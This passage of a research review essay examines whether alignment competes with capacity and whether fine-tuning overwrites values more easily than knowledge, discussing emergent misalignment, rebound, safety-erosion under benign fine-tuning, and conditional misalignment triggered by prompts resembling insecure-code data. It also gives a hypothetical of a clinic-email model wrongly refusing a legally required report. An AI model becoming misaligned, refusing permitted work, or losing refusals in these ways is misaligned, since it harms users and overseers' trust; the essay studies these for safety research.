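| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
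|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference remained after all the models went through the same fine-tuning, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of the covered situations, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did so in 9 percent. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, so training on descriptions of bad behaviour doesn't necessarily produce a bad disposition. These results come from choices between two written options, which are a weak test of how a model would act.

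Average scores on seven general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The table shows the tests most relevant to capacity and the two whose scores fell furthest. "Late" means the researchers added the documents only in the final 1 percent of training, which reduced misalignment almost as much.

| Test | Ordinary text | Documents throughout | Documents added late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 11% | 10% | 10% |
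| Exam questions (MMLU) | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| Easy science questions | 85% | 74% | 83% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 66% | 55% | 63% |
| Average of all seven | 49% | 45% | 47% |

If the new disposition had pushed out stored facts, scores on obscure facts should have dropped most. They hardly changed, though a score of 11 percent leaves little room to fall. When the documents ran throughout training, MMLU dropped by only 2 points, while easy science questions and physical reasoning dropped by 11. The late version lost 6 points on MMLU, so the common summary that MMLU was largely unaffected is true only of the main model.

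Competition for data is more plausible, but the amount of added text can't explain the losses by itself. Tice and colleagues added the documents to the ordinary text, which lowered the share of every other document by about 1 percent. Under the threshold rule that Gu and colleagues measured, this would affect rare facts as much as making the model about 0.9 percent smaller. Tice and colleagues suggest that the kind of text matters more, because the developers of the ordinary text had tuned it to do well on several of these tests. Changes in the order of the data may also have contributed, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs to measure chance variation. Training a model on the same amount of invented text about a harmless subject would show how much of the loss is related to values.

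### Values that move together

Values might also interfere with each other. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) built 29,568 combinations of a situation, a value and an action that supports or violates that value, and tested four models on about 9,000 of them. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values, such as security, power and tradition, in a circle with similar ones side by side. The models rated the actions before and after an attempt to strengthen or weaken one value. Chen and Shen then calculated how strongly the changes in each pair of values correlated across situations.

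Changing one value also changed others, and how they changed depended on which value was targeted. Conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours in Schwartz's circle, were often among the values most strongly tied to the rest. Two attempts that changed their target value by similar amounts could change the other values by different amounts.

Most of these attempts used only a prompt with two, four or eight examples. A prompt doesn't change the parameters, so a shortage of storage can't cause the values to move together. When Chen and Shen fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen3-4B, the overall co-movement scores were 0.10 to 0.16, close to the 0.09 to 0.15 they found with prompts. Shared representations explain both results more easily. A model that represents security and conformity in similar ways will tend to change its judgments about both together.

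The effect also looks small. The study's overall score combines the correlations between all ten values. Scores this low are possible only if the calculation excludes each value's perfect correlation with itself. In that case, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two different values. The study counts any such movement as a tax, whether good or bad. It also measures models' statements about actions rather than their behavior.

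### Two claims about bottlenecks

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, which compares 63 models from 16 families, Amin (2026) claims more directly that small models lack room. Within the Pythia family, larger models did better at choosing sensible endings to passages but worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Across eight sizes, the correlation between the two scores was −0.989. Amin estimates that the relationship turns positive at around 3.5 billion parameters, and argues that smaller models are too narrow to express both abilities in their output.

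All 63 are base models with no alignment training, so this isn't an alignment tax in the usual sense. A simpler explanation is that as a model gets better at predicting web text, it also gets better at repeating the misconceptions in it. That would fit Amin's finding that the conflict was absent in small models such as Phi and Qwen3, which were trained on carefully selected data.

Part of the case for a width bottleneck is that the correlation turns positive once each score is divided by the model's width. Amin acknowledges that this division can create a positive correlation by itself, as a made-up example shows:

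| Model | Width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Large | 8 | 60 | 35 | 7.5 | 4.4 |

The original scores move in opposite directions, but after the division both fall.

Amin also compares a model's internal representations of reasoning and truthfulness prompts before and after the output layer. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, their similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.64 at the output, and a wider output layer raised it to 0.81. But in the 410-million-parameter version, which is half as wide, the output layer increased the similarity. If width were the limit, the narrower model should have shown a larger drop. Amin explains this by saying that the problem arises only at the model size where the relationship between reasoning and truthfulness changes. That explanation depends on how training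 shapes the output layer as much as on the layer's capacity. The similarity scores also don't measure whether the model's answers are accurate.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, describes a limit that has nothing to do with parameters. People can express only part of what they want when they rate a model's responses, so their feedback carries limited information about their values. In the simplest case, a learner has to work out which of M equally likely goals a person has from feedback that carries at most C bits about it. Its error rate is then at least

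1 − (C + 1) ÷ log₂ M.

With 1,024 possible goals and 3 bits of feedback, the learner gets the goal wrong at least 60 percent of the time. More informative feedback would help, but a larger model would face the same limit because it would still lack the information needed to identify the goal.

### Rare exceptions to general values

Competition for storage is most plausible for exceptions to values. A general value such as keeping patients' secrets applies in many situations, while some exceptions come up rarely. In many countries, for example, doctors must report certain infections to the health authorities, and the list varies from place to place. A model can't work out the list from the general value, so it has to store the entries much as it stores other arbitrary facts.

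Suppose the general value takes 100 bits to store and saves 1 bit in each of 10,000 training examples. An exception takes 10 bits and saves 10 bits in each of the two examples where it matters:

| | Bits to store | Bits saved in training | Bits saved per stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General value | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Rare exception | 10 | 20 | 2 |

By the knapsack argument, a model short of capacity would store the general value but drop the exception to make room for any fact that saves more than 2 bits per stored bit. It would then apply the general value where it shouldn't. For example, a model handling a clinic's email might refuse to send a report that the law requires, and give a reasonable-sounding explanation about confidentiality.

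This is an inference from research on facts. None of these studies varied how often exceptions to a value appeared in training and then tested which exceptions models of different sizes retained.

The closest evidence is from Drake and Eberstadt, who varied the rank of their adapters. Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers to 10.4 percent of unrelated questions with a rank-1 adapter and 1.3 percent with a rank-64 adapter, even though it wrote insecure code more often at rank 64. When they retrained all the weights, broad misalignment almost disappeared. They suggest that a tightly restricted update uses a broad disposition already in the model, while a larger update can learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one. This fits the idea that a narrow exception is harder to learn than a general tendency.

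The restriction, however, more likely came from the number of directions the update could change than from a shortage of bits. With adapters on all the main weight matrices, as in most of the experiments, even a rank-1 update has about 8 million parameters in this model, and a habit of writing insecure code shouldn't need that much storage. The pattern was also absent in the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and training on openly harmful medical advice made the largest model broadly misaligned even when the researchers updated all its weights.

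Exceptions would take up little room. A million exceptions at 10 bits each come to 10 million bits, or 0.07 percent of the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters. The greater obstacle to learning them may be that they rarely appear in training. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 examples for safety training, so a situation that arises once in 10,000 examples would appear only once per pass. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about a thousand exposures to each fact to reach their full capacity.

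Researchers could separate the two causes by training models of several sizes on a general rule with arbitrary exceptions, along with unrelated facts that appear as often as the exceptions and take as many bits to store. If storage is the limit, adding facts that appear more often than the exceptions should make a small model lose the exceptions while a larger one keeps them, even if each exception still appears as many times as before. The small model should also lose exceptions and unrelated facts below about the same frequency in the training data.

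Many exceptions don't need separate storage. If a model has learned that a danger to someone's life overrides confidentiality, it can apply that principle to cases it has never seen. For exceptions that no principle predicts, such as a country's list of reportable infections, a developer can have the model look up the list. The model then needs only a general disposition to check the list and follow it.

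## Are values overwritten more easily than knowledge?

A model can easily lose a disposition even if adding it took few bits. Developers and users often train a finished model further, for example on mathematics problems, and this can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the new data are harmless. Ji and colleagues use an argument about compression to propose that models have elasticity, a tendency to return to their pretraining behaviour under further training, because pretraining uses far more data than alignment training. If so, values from alignment training should be easier to overwrite than knowledge from pretraining.

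### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues treat a model as a program that compresses a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small alignment dataset D₂ together. They arrange the possible responses in a tree that branches at every token. A finite model captures the tree only down to a certain depth, and larger models capture more levels. The model's predictions are an average over the two datasets, weighted by size:

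p = (|D₁| × p₁ + |D₂| × p₂) ÷ (|D₁| + |D₂|),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a response in each dataset.

The compression rate γ of a dataset is the length of its code under these shared predictions, divided by its original length. Some datasets are easier to compress than others, so Ji and colleagues define a normalized compression rate,

r = log M − γ,

where M is the number of endpoints in the part of the dataset's tree that the model captures.

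Their elasticity theorem describes what happens when a third dataset, D₃, joins the other two. It stands for further training and is much smaller than D₂. With l = |D₃| ÷ |D₂| and k = |D₁| ÷ |D₂|, the theorem states that

dr₂/dl = Θ(k × dr₁/dl).

The rate for the alignment data changes k times as fast as the rate for the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

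A simpler argument also leads to this inverse proportion. Before D₃ is added, the shared predictions minimize the total code length of D₁ and D₂. Near that minimum, a small change in the predictions barely changes the total code length, so the bits lost on one dataset must roughly equal the bits gained on the other. The larger dataset has more examples, so the code length per example changes less.

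Suppose the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data. Pretraining contains 10,000 responses to harmful requests, of which 1,000 are refusals. Alignment training adds one refusal, and further training adds one response that complies.

| Data so far | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10.000% |
| Pretraining and alignment | 10.009% |
| Pretraining, alignment and further training | 10.008% |

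In the last step, the code for the alignment example grows by 0.00014 bits, while the code for the average pretraining example shrinks by about 0.000000014 bits, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. If the new example had been another refusal, the code for the alignment data would have shrunk and the code for the pretraining data would have grown. The argument therefore predicts the relative size of the two changes, but which one grows depends on the new data.

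The published theorem makes the stronger claim that both normalized rates rise. That can't be right for a very small D₃, since one dataset's gain has to offset the other's loss. Ji and colleagues also interpret a rise in log M − γ as damage, but by their definition it rises when compression improves, because a lower γ means better compression.

### Does the argument fit real training?

A larger problem with the example is that alignment training barely works in it. One refusal among 10,000 older responses raises the refusal rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In practice, safety training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as Sun and colleagues found in their experiments. Real training happens in stages, and the latest stage can influence behaviour far more than its share of the data suggests.

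After alignment training, the model is no longer at the minimum for the combined data, so the argument about offsetting gains and losses doesn't apply. Later training also usually includes no pretraining text. If the model still returns to its old behaviour, the cause must lie in its weights or in the new data, but it can't be identified from the theorem.

The proof also assumes that response probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. A set of near-identical refusals and a collection of web pages are unlikely to share one distribution. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. But the Pareto assumption matters less than the assumption of joint training, because the simpler argument gives the same inverse proportion without assuming a Pareto distribution.

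A dataset's size is also a poor measure of how strongly it supports a value. Copying an alignment dataset ten times would make it ten times larger without adding information. Most pretraining text is irrelevant to how to answer a harmful request. If only one pretraining document in 10,000 were relevant, the two datasets in the example would have about equal weight.

The theorem has no term for the number of bits a value needs, and k, the ratio of pretraining to alignment data, doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The theory of elasticity therefore doesn't depend on models running out of capacity.

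### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested for two tendencies that elasticity should produce. The first is resistance, meaning that a pretrained model is harder to move away from its original behaviour than to move back. They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), saving a copy of each model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and vice versa.

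Training a later copy of a model back toward an earlier one gave a lower training loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. For the smaller Llama 2 model on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going from the second copy back to the first and 0.202 going forward. This is consistent with resistance, but the two directions used different target responses, and some responses are easier to predict than others. The later copy had also trained on more data before the comparison began.

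The second tendency is rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples began the second stage with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models nearing their pretraining behaviour.

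Reversing the order of positive and negative reviews produced the same pattern, so rebound doesn't depend on the first behaviour being desirable. The pattern also appeared with another training method and in a 72-billion-parameter model.

Rebound grew with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew with pretraining data when Ji and colleagues compared copies of TinyLlama, a small model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The effect of data fits the theorem, because more pretraining raises k, but the effect of size doesn't follow from it, and Ji and colleagues leave that to future work.

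The faster fall in both results may partly reflect faster learning. Larger models and models with more pretraining often learn new behaviour from fewer examples, and here the new examples taught the opposite behaviour. Faster learning explains less well why the models with the most positive training ended up lowest.

### Later tests of elasticity

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found rebound in newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They started from base models to exclude the effects of earlier alignment training. Under opposing training, safe behaviour quickly returned to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. This confirms that rebound occurs but gives less support to the claim that deeper alignment makes it faster.

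Bad behaviour proved just as easy to reverse. When Huang and colleagues first trained models to be broadly misaligned and then trained them on benign responses, misalignment fell sharply within a few steps. A recently learned disposition, good or bad, can be easy to undo, so good values don't seem especially fragile.

Tice and colleagues found no elasticity in a test with harmless data. They trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, about a fifth as much text as in supervised fine-tuning. Each model made misaligned choices about as often as it had after alignment training, regardless of its pretraining text. But narrow training on harmful advice made all four models broadly misaligned, even the one pretrained on billions of tokens of documents about well-behaved AI.

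### Other explanations for fragile alignment

One alternative explanation is that alignment training changes only a few outputs. Refusals often begin with the same few words, and once a model has written "I can't help with that", it almost always goes on to refuse. Later training that makes those opening words less likely can undo much of the safety behaviour.

Huang and colleagues derive a version of this effect from the way supervised fine-tuning works. Each step makes the next token in the training text more likely and pushes down other tokens in proportion to their current probability. In the simplest case, the resulting pull on safe behaviour is

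rebound = −a × Σsᵢ² + (1 − a) × Σuⱼ²,

where a is the probability of a safe response, and sᵢ and uⱼ are the probabilities of each possible next token given that the response will be safe or unsafe. Suppose a model responds safely 90 percent of the time, and its unsafe responses begin with any of 100 equally likely tokens. If every safe response begins with the same token, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about −0.90. If safe responses begin with ten equally likely tokens, it is only −0.09.

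To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe responses, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. Models trained on narrower sets started out equally safe but lost their safety faster, even when the later data were ordinary instructions. Elasticity based on data volume doesn't predict this difference. But the experiment doesn't directly measure the forces in the formula, and the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data.

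Another possibility is that safety depends on a few directions in weight space and later training disturbs them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that training on an unrelated task can do this even if its first steps avoid those directions. As the weights move, the gradient changes, and the curvature of the loss can bend the path towards them. The damage grows roughly as

curvature × distance².

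If the curvature along a safety direction is 100 times as high as elsewhere, moving a tenth as far does the same damage.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning one model on harmless data reduced its accuracy on science questions by about 10 percent but reduced its refusals much more. The paper estimates that safety depends on about 8 main directions and general usefulness on about 11, a gap too small to explain the difference by itself. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning made the loss more sharply curved along safety directions in late feed-forward layers, while leaving the curvature for useful abilities largely intact.

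The training procedure matters as well as the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learned a narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early could avoid most of the misalignment. For GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3 percent of its original value removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and preserved 97.7 percent of task performance. Both runs used the same data, so the volume of data can't explain the difference.

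*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) combines elasticity with interference. It proposes that the examples an aligned model predicts worst do the most to restore its pretraining behaviour, because they produce the largest gradients. A few such examples could therefore restore more of that behaviour than a large amount of text the model already predicts well.

These explanations make different predictions about what extra capacity should do if the training data stay the same:

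| Explanation | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|
| Shortage of storage | Values should survive better because new information needn't displace them |
| Elasticity | The theorem predicts no particular change; Ji and colleagues observed more rebound |
| Changes to a few outputs | Little change unless safe responses also become more varied |
| Interference in a few directions | Values should survive better only if the tasks come to share fewer directions |

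Rebound increases with model size, which is evidence against a shortage of storage as the cause. This doesn't show which other explanation is right, because larger models may learn faster and may also represent safety differently. Researchers would need to match models for how quickly they learn the new task before comparing how much of the old behaviour they lose.

### How facts survive training stages

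Studies of knowledge usually find smaller changes. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 benchmarks to compare nearly 30 models before and after a stage of training. It counted each question that a model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly after it, so that newly learned answers didn't offset forgotten ones.

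They also corrected for lucky guesses. If a and b are accuracy before and after training, and each question has m options, the expected share of questions that change from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − a) ÷ (m − 1) × (1 − b).

If each question has four options and accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent, the correction is 0.2 ÷ 3 × 0.3, or 2 percent of all questions. A model that switched from right to wrong on 15 percent of questions would have a corrected forgetting rate of 13 percent.

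Forgetting was low to moderate in most cases. Instruction tuning caused larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge but improved mathematics. Training base models to reason in writing produced even larger gains in mathematics and logic, but caused moderate losses in knowledge and large losses in culture. Larger models generally forgot less, whereas Ji and colleagues found that rebound increased with model size.

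Some of the apparent forgetting came from changes in how models answered. After further training on code, for example, a model asked about a US president might append a program to its answer, making it hard to grade. Harmon and colleagues caution that a wrong answer after training doesn't prove the model lost the fact. Forgetting also depends on the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

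### How values shift

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances through training. They gave Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a set of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each response as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change in stance came early in supervised fine-tuning. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also changes the stances a model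 expresses. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues found no decline on general benchmarks, including MMLU, during this fine-tuning. So these models' stated stances changed a lot while their measured knowledge stayed about the same.

Standard preference training, a later stage that teaches a model to favour some responses over others, usually changed those stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although one method raised support on climate questions by 27 points. The preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets mostly take the same stance, so training on them does little to change the model's. With pairs built to take opposite stances, one method produced large shifts, while another produced almost none because it penalizes departures from the starting model.

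Google DeepMind found similar stability in much larger models. Its researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released versions, which had gone through further training stages. The two versions of each model behaved similarly on tests of safety and misalignment. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families, but the result shows that further training stages don't necessarily change a model's values.

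### Is the comparison fair?

These results suggest that later training often changes refusals and stated stances more than scores on knowledge tests. They don't show that values are inherently easier to overwrite, because researchers usually test the two differently. To test values, they often train a model on the opposite behaviour, while to test knowledge, they mostly train it on something unrelated, such as code, and almost never on false answers to the test questions. The fairest comparisons use harmless data for both, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* does, but Tice and colleagues found that harmless data don't always weaken values.

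Scores on refusal and knowledge tests also respond differently to a small change in the model. Refusals of many requests may depend on one shared tendency, whereas a knowledge test covers many separate facts. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal is above zero, and this signal is normally distributed across harmful requests with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The model refuses 98 percent of these requests. If training lowers the signal by 1 for every request, refusals drop to 50 percent. Losing one fact lowers the score on a thousand-fact knowledge test by only 0.1 percentage points.

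When a model learned something may matter more than whether it is a value or a fact. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, a model that learned facts one after another by repetition soon failed questions about the earlier ones, so knowledge learned late in training can be as fragile as a refusal. A fair comparison would teach facts and a disposition in the same stage, with equal amounts of data, and then apply the same unrelated training to both.

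A test of whether values are overwritten more easily than knowledge would also have to check for traces of what the model seems to have lost, since values, like unlearned facts, can persist after a model stops showing them. Huang and colleagues trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until the models scored about the same as before the training, and then trained them on it again. Models that were trained longer the first time relearned the behaviour faster. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this, because their scores had already returned to the baseline.

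*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a trace of earlier training that was visible without retraining the model. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on a standard test. When its instructions resembled the insecure code data, it gave them ten times as often, though still only 0.41 percent of the time.
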